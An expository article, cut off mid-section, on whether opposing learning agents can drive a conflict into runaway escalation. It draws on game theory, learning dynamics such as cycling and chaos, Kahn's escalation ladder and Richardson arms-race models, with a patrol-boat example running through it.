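# Can escalation run away when opposing learning agents interact?

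## What escalation between learning systems means

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. States, firms and security teams have begun to automate parts of their rivalries, and some of the systems they use adapt to what the other side does. Researchers in game theory, machine learning and strategic studies therefore ask whether two such systems, each working as intended, could drive a conflict to a level neither side wanted.

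Suppose two countries claim the same strait. Each has an automated system that decides every morning how many patrol boats to send, and both systems send 10% more boats than the other side last sent. Country A sends 10, B answers with 11, A with 12.1, and B with 13.3 (the example allows fractions of a boat). Each round, in which both sides respond once, multiplies the number of boats by 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. This factor is the feedback gain. When it is above 1, the patrols grow every round. A's 10 boats become about 98 after twelve rounds, and if each country owns 100, the rule will soon require more boats than they have. If each side instead sent 10% fewer boats than the other, the gain would be 0.81, and A's patrol would shrink to less than one boat by the eleventh round. Damping is anything that lowers the gain so that disturbances die out.

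The gain depends on both systems. Suppose A's system sends 20 percent more patrols than it meets and B's sends 10 percent fewer. B's designers could test their system and truthfully call it restrained, but the patrols would still grow, because 1.2 × 0.9 is 1.08. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that individually safe AI agents can form an unsafe system when they interact.

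In game theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose one in each situation, such as "send a tenth more." A learning agent changes how it acts in response to the results of its earlier actions. The two patrol systems are playing a game in the sense that each side's result, or payoff, depends on what both of them do. If the countries cared only about their share of the strait, the game would be zero-sum, meaning one side's gain would be exactly the other's loss. But both pay for fuel and both lose if boats collide, so the game, like most real conflicts, is general-sum, which means both sides can gain or both can lose.

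In a simplified version, each country chooses either a light patrol or a heavy one. If both choose light, each gets 3, and if both choose heavy, each gets 1. If only one chooses heavy, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. When both patrols are light, either country can do better by switching to heavy. When both are heavy, neither can gain by switching alone, because its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Two heavy patrols are therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no side gains by changing only its own. Each country gets 1 in this equilibrium, although each would get 3 if both chose light patrols.

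### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists three ways in which groups of AI agents fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors that lead to these failures. One factor, "destabilising dynamics", covers feedback loops, cycles and chaos, along with abrupt shifts in a whole system's behaviour and the trouble agents have in conditions unlike their training. This grouping is sensible for a survey, but cycles and runaway feedback loops have different consequences, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

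The two heavy patrols are a costly stable outcome, a resting point that is worse for both sides than another they could reach. To show that a real contest has ended this way, an observer needs to see that the policies have stopped changing and that they return to the same point after a small disturbance. The observer also needs to know the payoffs, because counting boats doesn't show whether both countries would be better off with fewer. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly, for any outcome of a general-sum game that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. This includes wars, lawsuits and exhausted fisheries, whether or not the situation has settled.

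Cycling arises in a different kind of game. Suppose the strait has a northern and a southern channel, and A's boats try to meet B's while B's try to avoid them. A's system learns that B favours the north and shifts north. B's system learns this and shifts south, and A's follows. The policies can cycle like this indefinitely while the number of boats stays the same. Chaotic policies also stay within bounds, but tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can predict their course. An observer could recognise cycling from a long record in which the policies keep returning close to earlier ones. To detect chaos, the observer would have to run the contest twice from almost the same start and see whether the two courses diverge. Much of the theory concerns no-regret learning, in which an agent's average result approaches that of the best single fixed action in hindsight. An agent can achieve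 this even if its policy never settles. Hammond and colleagues note that cycles are not necessarily risky in themselves. As of early 2025, they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems.

Runaway escalation, as in the case with the gain of 1.21, feeds on itself until it reaches a physical limit (the country runs out of boats), an outside stop (a minister intervenes) or an irreversible act (someone sinks a boat). To establish it, an observer has to show that each side's increases are responses to the other's and that the gain stays above 1 over several rounds. A rising count is not enough, because both systems might be responding to a third country's fishing fleet rather than to each other. In a simulation, an observer can test whether A is responding to B by holding B's patrol constant and seeing whether A's stops growing, but this is seldom possible in real conflicts.

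A short record can be misleading, because five rounds of growth may be the rising part of a cycle, the approach to a costly stable outcome, or the start of a runaway. One outcome can also turn into another. For example, a runaway becomes a costly stable outcome once both countries have all 100 boats at sea and neither dares withdraw any.

The further condition, "in a way neither designer intended", concerns people. The RAND monograph *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), written for the US Air Force, distinguishes three mechanisms. Escalation is deliberate when a side knowingly raises the stakes. It is accidental when the triggering event was a mistake. In August 1940, for example, German bombers hit London in error, Britain raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange helped bring on the Blitz. Escalation is inadvertent when a side acts intentionally but does not realize that the enemy will see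 the action as escalation. For example, in 1950 UN forces advanced into North Korea after Washington had dismissed the chance that China would enter the war. Beijing, which thought it had given warning, sent in its army.

The patrol systems come closest to inadvertent escalation, except that no commander decides on any single step. B's designers intended the rule that produced every dispatch, but nobody intended there to be a hundred boats. We can call such an escalation unintended only if we know what the designers told the system to pursue and whether they would have approved the course had they foreseen it. If A's government chose its 20 percent rule to frighten B out of the strait, the escalation is A's own doing, even if it surprises B. Laboratory studies face the same difficulty, because an agent that escalates after researchers tell it to win by any means is following its instructions.

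### What learning adds

Escalation can spiral without learning. The boats so far have followed two fixed rules, and each rule's response still provoked a stronger one from the other. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races also assume fixed responses. When systems learn, their rules can change, and the effect on escalation depends on when they change.

Many agents adapt only before release. In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent by trial and error, so that actions followed by reward become more likely. They often use self-play, where the agent practises against copies or earlier versions of itself. If they then stop the agent from learning, it follows a fixed, perhaps very elaborate, rule in the strait. The opponents that shaped this rule may have been nothing like B's system.

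Developers may instead collect the record of each mission, retrain the agent and release a new version. The policy then changes every few weeks, and people can examine it between changes. Selection can have a similar effect without any retraining. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers and users discard agents that perform badly and keep those that perform well. If navies keep the systems that held the strait, and those systems sent the most boats, the fleet as a whole drifts toward larger responses even though no individual system has learned anything.

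An agent that learns while in use can change its behavior without its developer releasing a new version. Each day's results alter the rule it follows the next day, possibly with nobody watching. The "model cards" that developers usually publish suit such an agent poorly because they describe one trained system, frozen before deployment.

Language-model agents are hard to classify. Such an agent is a large language model given a role and a choice of actions, usually without further training during play. Its parameters stay fixed, but its prompt contains the history of the contest, and its choices depend on that history. One could describe the agent as a single fixed rule from histories to actions, though one far more complicated than "send a tenth more". An opponent across the strait cannot tell whether the agent is following a fixed rule or learning, and sees only that it behaves differently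 now than it did last week. By the definition of a learning agent, a language-model agent qualifies whenever its prompt includes the results of its own earlier moves.

If two systems follow simple fixed rules, an engineer who knows both rules can multiply two numbers to tell whether the patrols will grow. If the systems keep learning, that result may no longer hold. Suppose each system leaves the test range sending 0.9 times as many boats as it meets, which gives a safe gain of 0.81. Each then learns in use, with a reward for every day on which it has the larger patrol. Occasionally a system tries a bigger response, is rewarded, and becomes slightly more likely to respond that way again. Both factors gradually rise, and once their product passes 1 the patrols begin to escalate, possibly months after the tests ended. This upward drift isn't inevitable, because a reward that also penalized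 fuel use and collisions could push the responses down, and learning would then dampen the escalation.

In Hammond and colleagues' formal account, agents that do not adapt have fixed strategies, and only their actions and the state of the world vary over time. When agents do adapt, their strategies also vary, and learning algorithms and settings such as the learning rate (how far each new result shifts the policy) control how. Each agent also changes the conditions the other was trained for simply by adapting. Hammond and colleagues caution that most theoretical and experimental work on these dynamics had examined small abstract games with simple learning algorithms.

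### Kahn's ladder, and escalation in more than one direction

As conflicts escalate, they change in kind as well as in measures such as the number of boats. The best-known attempt to put those changes in order is the escalation ladder of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. His book *On Escalation* (1965) arranges a confrontation between two superpowers into 44 rungs. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), the ladder runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, through six thresholds to "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. More than half the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons.

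Kahn did not think that a crisis had to escalate. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) collects passages from the book in which he calls the ladder a "methodological device" and writes that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". He describes a typical escalation as a "competition in risk-taking", in which either side could win by trying harder if the other did not cancel the effort by doing the same, but both hold back mostly for fear that the other will overreact. An agent that never faced an overreacting opponent in training has had no occasion to learn this restraint.

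*Dangerous Thresholds* gives two reasons why a ladder is a poor metaphor for escalation. First, conflicts can escalate in many directions, and it is often unclear which of two steps is more extreme, such as the first conventional bombing of a city or the first gas attack on a military target. Second, people often escalate by mistake, but "you cannot fall up a ladder". The monograph instead compares escalation to crossing a treacherous mountainside, with the worst outcomes at the bottom.

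It also separates vertical escalation, which raises the intensity of a conflict through new weapons or new kinds of target, from horizontal escalation, which widens the conflict's area. Firing warning shots from A's boats would be vertical escalation, sending A's patrols into a second strait would be horizontal, and blockading B's home ports could be both.

The monograph defines escalation as a rise in intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one party considers significant. These thresholds are subjective and easy to miss. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the campaign's first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

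For the patrol systems, this means that the feedback gain measures only part of the escalation. The number of boats might grow for weeks without anyone in either capital feeling that the dispute had changed in character, while a single warning shot could change it at once, even if neither side added a boat. Much depends on which actions the designers let the system take. A system that can only choose a number of boats stops at 100, though the governments behind it could escalate further.

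On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, raised the possibility of a "flash war" that escalates too fast for people to control. Hammond and colleagues expect more destabilising dynamics as fast-moving agents spread. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which is about nuclear risk rather than learning agents specifically, also sets out the case that such fears are exaggerated, chiefly because militaries want weapons that work and want to keep control of them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) calls the fear of machines launching nuclear weapons misplaced, but predicts that rival military AIs will probably first meet in a live, high-stakes confrontation.

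## What mathematics proves about learning in games

Developers often train an agent by treating its rivals as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that this is sound while the rivals' policies stay fixed but fails once all the agents are changing at the same time. To find out what happens then, mathematicians have to analyze all the learners together, and they have mostly done so in games far simpler than a dispute over a strait.

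### Two numbers that chase each other

In the simplest of these games, one side controls a number x and tries to minimize f(x,y) = xy, while the other controls a number y and tries to maximize it. The game is zero-sum, and its only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither side can change the value by moving alone.

Suppose each side learns by small gradient steps, moving its own number in whichever direction would improve its result. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so a step of size η replaces x with x − ηy and y with y + ηx. If both numbers start positive, x falls and y rises. Once x is negative, y falls too, and once y is also negative, x rises again. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to image-generating networks that learn by competing with a second network, sets this game as an exercise. With infinitely small steps, the pair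 circles the equilibrium forever at its starting distance.

Real algorithms take steps of a definite size. After one step, the squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

so the distance grows by the same factor wherever the pair happens to be. With a step size of 0.1 the factor is √1.01, or about 1.005. One trip round the equilibrium takes about 63 steps. After 100 steps the pair is about 1.64 times as far out as at the start, and after 1,000 steps about 145 times. The same calculation in *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities* (2018) shows that simultaneous steps lead away from the equilibrium for every choice of step size.

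The drift occurs because each step follows a straight line along the tangent of a circle and therefore ends slightly outside it. With steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the sides would need 1,000 steps instead of 100 to cover the same stretch, but the distance would grow by about 5 percent instead of 64. The drift also nearly disappears if the two sides take turns, so that the second responds to the number the first has just chosen. As *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) explains, taking turns works like a symplectic integrator, a method that keeps simulated physical systems from gaining energy.

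A factor above 1 at every step resembles the feedback gain of the patrol boats. If x and y were amounts of, say, jamming power, the widening swings would be a kind of escalation. But they widen without limit only because x and y can be any numbers. Awi, Hynd and Mawi (2020), in *Continuous time approximation of Nash equilibria*, solved the game in continuous time with both numbers limited to between −1 and 1, which confines the pair to a square. A pair that starts within distance 1 of the equilibrium circles it at that starting distance. A pair that starts farther out, in a corner of the square, runs into a side, slides along it, and joins the circle of radius 1 within a finite time.

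### What changes when the numbers are probabilities

The contest over the northern and southern channels, in which A's boats try to meet B's and B's try to avoid them, is the same game confined to this square. Let p be the probability that A goes north and q the probability that B does, and suppose A gains 1 from B when they meet and loses 1 when they don't. A's average payoff is then (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If we write y for 2p − 1 and x for 2q − 1, this is xy again, with x and y both between −1 and 1. Game theorists call this game matching pennies. At the equilibrium, each side picks a channel by tossing a fair coin. At the edge of the square, at least one side is certain to go north or certain to go south, and play can't move past the edge because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1.

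Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, worked out what happens here when the steps have a fixed size. Each player keeps a running tally of what each of its actions would have earned so far, and turns the tallies into probabilities. The tallies spiral outward forever, as x and y did in the unrestricted game. The probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, and after a finite number of steps at least one player is always putting all its probability on a single action. The spiral's radius grows by a roughly constant amount each turn, and wider turns take longer, so each side stays at one extreme for longer and longer before it switches. In the strait, A might send every boat north for a week, later for two weeks, and later still for a month. The tallies in each system's memory grow without bound, but the fleet stays the same size.

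### Why play keeps coming back

Gradient learning belongs to a family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". A player using such a rule tallies what each action would have earned, then chooses the mixture of actions with the best tally after subtracting a penalty for being too one-sided. Different penalties give different rules. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved a result for the whole family when players learn in continuous time and the game is zero-sum with an interior equilibrium, meaning one in which every action has some probability of being chosen. Under these conditions, almost every course of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, holds even if the players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of players who compete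 in pairs.

The proof rests on two facts. The first is that a small ball of starting points in the space of tallies (more exactly, of the differences between tallies) may stretch and twist as play proceeds, but its volume stays constant. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) attributes this to each action's payoff depending only on what the other players are doing, so that a player's own tallies do not feed back directly into their own growth. The second fact is that a certain quantity never changes during play, just as the radius never changes in the continuous xy game, and this keeps each course within a bounded region. A ball that can neither shrink nor leave a bounded region must eventually overlap places it has already been.

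If the game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses, then wander among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which each side plays one action with certainty. Few zero-sum games of interest have such an equilibrium, because a side that always plays the same action is usually easy to exploit.

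The theorem assumes continuous time, and play in discrete rounds can behave differently. Under multiplicative weights, one of the most widely studied rules in the family, a player updates the probability of each action after every round by multiplying it by a factor that is larger the better the action did, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that when the equilibrium is interior, this rule carries play away from it and toward the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. This happens even if the players use different step sizes or shrink them over time. According to *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), play near the boundary can be highly unpredictable. Other learning rules bring play to rest in zero-sum games, so these results apply to particular, though very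 common, ways of learning.

### Chaos in a children's game

Play that keeps returning to its start may still be impossible to forecast. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by reinforcement in continuous time, so that actions that do better than average become more frequent. Their only change to the usual rules was that a tie gives one player a small gain ε and the other an equal loss, which keeps the game zero-sum.

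When ε is 0, play follows regular loops. When it is 0.25 or 0.5, some starting points lead to regular motion and others to chaos. Of the five starting points tabulated, three were chaotic at 0.25 and four at 0.5. In the most sensitive case, the gap between two almost identical starts widened by an average of about 6 percent per unit of time, so a difference of one part in a million would need roughly 220 units to become large. Regular and chaotic starting points are so finely mixed that nobody can tell in advance which kind an arbitrary start will be.

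Sato and colleagues suggested that clever players might end up in chaos because an agent with even a crude ability to extrapolate can exploit an opponent whose learning follows a regular pattern. They conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners will therefore either reach a Nash equilibrium or become unpredictable to each other. They did not prove this, and the players they studied don't try to forecast.

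Rock-paper-scissors is one game, and perhaps an unusual one. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked how common chaos is by generating two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player. They varied two things. One was the correlation between the players' payoffs, from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated) and beyond. The other was how quickly the players forgot old results, compared with how strongly they favored moves that had done well. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, repeated the exercise for more than two players. Their combined findings look roughly like this:

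| Players' interests | Short memory | Long memory | Effect of adding players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly opposed | One resting point | Chaos | Chaos extends to shorter memories |
| Mostly shared | One resting point | One of many resting points | Region with many resting points grows |

Play can also repeat in cycles, especially when the payoffs are nearly unrelated. As the number of players goes to infinity, the range of conditions under which play reliably reaches a single resting point shrinks to nothing. Sanders and colleagues derived this result analytically for games with very many moves, because simulations soon become unmanageable. A game with ten players and ten moves each would need a hundred billion random payoffs.

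Two-player zero-sum games are the most stable of the opposed games when players gradually forget old results. This doesn't contradict the recurrence theorem, which assumes that players give every past result equal weight forever. Sanders and colleagues found chaos in two-player zero-sum games only as memory approached that limit. Forgetting acts as damping because it removes some of the momentum that carries players past the resting point. The resting point they reach is generally only near the Nash equilibrium, because a forgetful player never accumulates enough evidence to commit fully to the best action. With three or more players, chaos persists under some forgetting even when the payoffs add up to zero.

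It is unclear how closely random games resemble real conflicts. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with published experiments on how people learn, and concluded that human decision-making may well lie near or inside the chaotic region. However, most of those experiments used games with few moves. Real payoffs also have structure. A country that dislikes losing one boat dislikes losing two even more, whereas in a random game the payoffs of neighboring moves are unrelated.

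### Games in which no rule reaches equilibrium from everywhere

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that, for some games, no learning rule of a certain kind always finds a Nash equilibrium. The results above do not rule out such a rule. The proof covers any "dynamics", meaning a continuous rule that determines all players' next policies from their current ones. The example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. Under any dynamics, either some starting policies never lead to an equilibrium, or the players leave an equilibrium they had already reached.

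The reason is topological. The set of all possible policy pairs in this game is a solid four-dimensional block with no holes, while the loop of equilibria surrounds a hole. Roughly speaking, dynamics that drew every starting point onto the loop and left the loop's own points in place would shrink the block onto the loop without tearing it, which no continuous motion can do.

Milionis and colleagues found that in some games no dynamics converge even to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no side can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. With payoffs running from 0 to 1, this holds for values of ε up to about 0.09. The set of such games has positive measure, so a game with randomly drawn payoffs has a nonzero, though possibly small, chance of being one of them.

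The theorem covers only rules that are deterministic and memoryless. The proof does not apply if players randomize their search or choose their direction based on the history of play, and at least one randomized rule is known to reach approximate equilibria almost certainly. The theorem therefore does not cover a language-model agent whose prompt contains the record of a crisis.

For exact equilibria, the example is also a special case because it is degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost any small change would remove. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show that two-player games without such coincidences do have dynamics that always converge. One such dynamic is to choose an equilibrium and move straight toward it. But the players must know where the equilibrium is before they can take the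 first step, and computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no efficient method can find one in general. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Biggar and colleagues prove that if players could efficiently compute each step toward the chosen equilibrium, every problem in PPAD would have an efficient solution, which most experts doubt. They also construct a more elaborate family of convergent dynamics and show that computing its steps efficiently would have a similarly implausible consequence.

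From this they propose an Impossibility Conjecture, which holds that no dynamics with efficiently computable steps converge to equilibrium in every game, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. The conjecture was open when they published it. It does not follow from the hardness of finding equilibria, because learners could take steps that are easy to compute and still need an astronomical number of them. Biggar and colleagues also argue formally that the usual style of proof in this area is unlikely to settle it. If the conjecture is true, designers cannot expect any practical learning rule to bring two systems to equilibrium in every game, though they may still find rules that work in the games they care about.

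Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024), in *Swim till You Sink*, use sink equilibria instead of Nash equilibria to predict where learners end up. An arrow runs from one combination of actions to another whenever a single player could make the switch without losing by it. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations that can all be reached from one another by following arrows, and that no arrow leaves. In the game of light and heavy patrols, the only sink is the pair of heavy patrols. In the channel contest, the sink contains all four combinations, because in each of them one side would rather be in the other channel. A computer can find the sinks in time nearly proportional to the size of the written-out game, so they are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. For a particular noisy learning rule, Hakim and colleagues can also estimate how likely play is to end in each sink.

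### Why the averages can look calm

A designer who recorded only averages might miss this movement. In the continuous xy game, the pair never gets closer to the equilibrium, but its average position over a long period tends to (0, 0) because that is the center of the circle. Bailey and Piliouras showed that the average policies approach the equilibrium even in the spiraling version of matching pennies, because the players' increasingly long stays at opposite extremes cancel out.

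No-regret learning gives a more general explanation. An agent's regret is how much less it earned per round, on average, than the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight. Suppose A and B have played a zero-sum game for a long time, A received v per round on average, and each side's regret is at most r. Then no action of A's would have earned more than v + r against B's average behavior, and no action of B's would have held A's average behavior below v − r. So if both sides had played their averages all along, neither could have gained more than 2r by deviating. As r shrinks to zero, the averages get arbitrarily close to equilibrium play. This holds for any order of play, even if play circled, spiraled or was chaotic.

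Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that in continuous time the regret of their learners is at most a constant divided by the time elapsed, whatever the opponents do. They also point out that analyzing regret does not show whether a system settles or cycles. Sato and colleagues note that their chaotic players receive the equilibrium payoff on average, but their payoffs vary more from one move to the next than at equilibrium, so a player who dislikes risk would prefer the equilibrium.

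In other games, players can do worse than at equilibrium even when their average behavior converges to it. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, studied a large population choosing between two roads whose delays rise with traffic. When people adapt too quickly, the traffic can become chaotic. The average number on each road still converges to its equilibrium value, but the average delay is higher than at equilibrium, even though the drivers' interests are closely aligned. As a simplified example, suppose the delay on a road equals the fraction of drivers on it. An even split gives everyone a delay of 0.5. If 80 percent take one road and then switch to the other, each road still carries half the traffic on average, but the average driver's delay is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.

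Low regret can also coexist with an outcome that is bad for both sides, and in the game of light and heavy patrols, low regret guarantees such an outcome. Whatever the other country does, a heavy patrol earns 1 more than a light one. An agent that sends light patrols on a tenth of all days therefore has a regret of 0.1, and to bring its regret down to zero it must almost entirely stop sending them. Two no-regret learners will therefore end up in the stable outcome of two heavy patrols, which is worse for both than two light ones. Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so it doesn't account for the chance that restraint by one side would have led to restraint by the other.

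### From restless policies to rising conflict

In nearly all of the theorems, the players choose from a list of actions fixed in advance, and learning changes only how likely they are to choose each one. When play becomes chaotic in one of Galla and Farmer's games, the players switch unpredictably among the same 50 moves, none of which is more violent than the others. For the most part, then, the theorems do not support the claim that learning systems will destabilize a conflict.

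Agents can still escalate within a fixed list of actions if some are more violent than others. If a game had Kahn's 44 rungs as its actions, and each rung gave a higher reward than the one below it whatever the opponent did, learners would climb to the top and stay there, and their policies would converge. The two heavy patrols are a small example, since both sides escalate and then their learning converges. Play can also keep changing without escalating, so we can infer little about whether violence will rise from a proof that policies do not converge.

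Mutual ruin also cannot occur in a zero-sum game, however the players learn, because the modeler's choice of payoffs excludes it. Suppose a collision in the strait would give each country a payoff of −100. A zero-sum game cannot include that outcome, because the two payoffs must sum to zero. Mertikopoulos and colleagues extend their theorem to games that become zero-sum once each side's payoffs are suitably rescaled, but in those games, too, whatever is worse for one side is better for the other. Reassuring results about zero-sum games, such as the good average payoffs, therefore don't apply to wars that both sides can lose. Galla and Farmer's intermediate games do allow joint losses, and in the chaotic ones the players' total payoff fluctuates in bursts separated by quiet periods. Of all these results, these are the closest to a real conflict, though the bursts stay within the range of the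 payoffs drawn at the start.

The unrestricted xy game is the exception, because the quantities themselves grow. Engineers should take that kind of spiral seriously wherever a system controls an amount, such as a price, a transmission power or a number of boats, and both sides adjust it in large simultaneous steps. Even so, one side's loss in that game always equals the other's gain, so the growing swings never leave both sides worse off at once.

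Cycling by itself becomes dangerous when one of the actions in the cycle is irreversible. Suppose A's system can also fire on B's boats, and over the long run it does so on 1 percent of days. If the chance is a steady 1 percent a day, a 50-day trial has about a 40 percent chance of revealing the behavior. If the system instead fires on ten consecutive days in every thousand, the average is the same, but a 50-day trial has only about a 6 percent chance of including any of those days. In either case, a system in service for a thousand days is almost certain to fire. The average payoff over those thousand days no longer matters, because the first shot may end the contest in its current form.

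Such long quiet periods do occur in the models. In the most complex of Galla and Farmer's chaotic games, a move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for long stretches and then, in occasional bursts, become highly probable. No amount of testing during a quiet stretch would reveal such a move. A designer can learn more from a list of the action combinations in the game's sinks, which shows whether learning can keep returning to firing. The models are less useful for understanding how an agent would learn the consequences of firing. In most of them, players see what every action would have earned, including actions they never tried, whereas a real system that has never fired on anyone has no such record to learn from.

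## Feedback models of arms races and pre-emption

Unlike most of the theorems about learning, models of arms races describe amounts, such as missiles or military spending, that can grow on both sides at once. The best-known model is a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who tried to explain war mathematically.

### Richardson's equations

If x and y are the armaments of countries A and B, the equations are

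dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which A's armaments grow. The term ky means that A builds faster the more arms B has, and k measures how strongly A reacts. The term −ax represents restraint, because a larger arsenal costs more to keep. The constant g is A's grievance against B, which makes A arm even if B has no arms. A negative g represents goodwill. The letters l, b and h have the same meanings for B.

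The two countries are at rest when ax = ky + g and by = lx + h, which gives x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). To find out whether they return there after a disturbance, let u and v be their distances from this point. The grievances cancel, leaving du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv. If u and v both grow in proportion to e^(rt), then (r + a)u = kv and (r + b)v = lu, and multiplying these together gives

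(r + a)(r + b) = kl, or r² + (a + b)r + (ab − kl) = 0.

Both solutions for r are real. Their sum is −(a + b) and their product is ab − kl. If ab > kl, both are negative and every disturbance dies out. If ab < kl, one is positive, and the armaments grow exponentially.

This is the patrol-boat rule in continuous form. If B permanently added one unit, A would eventually add k/a units in response, and B would answer each of those with l/b more. The feedback gain is therefore kl/(ab), which is below 1 exactly when ab > kl. (A gain above 1 in discrete steps drove a textbook's price into the millions of dollars when two booksellers' pricing programs met in 2011.)

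Suppose a, b, g and h are all 1. If k = l = 0.5, the gain is 0.25 and both countries settle at 2. If neither reacted to the other, both would settle at 1, so the rivalry doubles both arsenals without giving either country a lead. That looks like a costly stable outcome, although the equations contain no payoffs to confirm it.

If k = l = 1.2, the gain is 1.44. When the two countries have equal armaments, dx/dt = 0.2x + 1, so as armaments become large, their proportional growth rate approaches 0.2 and they double about every 3.5 time units. If both countries start with no armaments, each has 32 after 10 time units and 268 after 20.

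Close to the threshold, the two outcomes are hard to tell apart without a long record. After 10 time units, each country's arms level is 9.5 if k = l = 0.99 and 10.5 if k = l = 1.01. In the first case it eventually settles at 100, while in the second it reaches about 1,900 after 300 time units.

### Slow reactions

Governments take time to gather intelligence, debate and build. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, examine a version in which each country acts on figures that are τ time units old:

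dx/dt = k y(t − τ) − a x(t − τ) + g

with the matching equation for B. The delay sits both in the reaction to the rival and in a country's restraint over its own arsenal. They prove that when ab > kl the resting point is stable only if τ is less than

π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)].

For the first worked case this limit is π/3, or about 1.05 time units. With a longer delay the armaments oscillate, because a country keeps building after it has passed the right level and then keeps cutting for too long. In this case the lead starts to swing first, from A to B and back. Near the limit a full swing takes about four times the delay. The two countries' combined armaments still settle unless the delay exceeds about 3.1. Faria and Martynyuk correct an earlier analysis of the same equations that had put the limit three times too high.

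In the linear equations, oscillations beyond the limit grow forever. Faria and Martynyuk add nonlinear terms that make hostility depend on the size of the arsenals. If hostility levels off as the arsenals become very large, the result is probably a bounded cycle. If hostility accelerates, no stable cycle exists to contain a growing disturbance, and the race can run away.

They conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible, even if both sides want it. This conclusion depends on what is delayed. If each country sees its rival's armaments late but knows and controls its own at once, the equation for r becomes (r + a)(r + b) = kl e^(−2rτ). When r is zero or positive, the left side is at least ab and the right side is at most kl. So if ab > kl, meaning the gain is below 1, no disturbance can keep growing, however long the delay. (Comparing the magnitudes of the two sides also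 rules out growing oscillations, for which r is complex.) Delayed information about the rival therefore cannot cause runaway escalation in this model while the gain is below 1. A system that commits its own boats days ahead and cannot recall them is more prone to it.

Delay also slows a runaway. In the second worked case, if each country sees the other one time unit late, the growth rate falls from 0.2 to about 0.09 and the doubling time rises from 3.5 to 7.4 time units. Machines that react instantly would avoid the oscillations, but their escalation would run away faster if the gain were above 1.

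### Thresholds between containment and runaway

The same two equations can lead to disarmament or to runaway, depending on how heavily armed the countries are at the start. With k and l still at 1.2 but g and h both at −1, each country feels some goodwill. Adding the equations shows that the combined armaments, S, change at the rate 0.2S − 2. S therefore grows without limit if it starts above 10, but falls until both countries have disarmed if it starts below 10.

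Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, find a similar dividing line in a race between a cyber attacker and a defender who both use AI agents. The attacker has a capability C. The defender has a stock of prevention P, built up by removing tools and credentials that an attacker could exploit. With their illustrative numbers,

dC/dt = C(0.5e^(−P) − 0.1)

dP/dt = 0.3 − 0.5C

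Prevention slows the attacker's growth because it leaves less to exploit. The defender adds prevention at a rate of 0.3, but a more capable attacker keeps finding new weaknesses that offset some of this gain. Attacker capability and prevention are in balance at C = 0.6 and P = 1.61, and the dividing line passes through this point.

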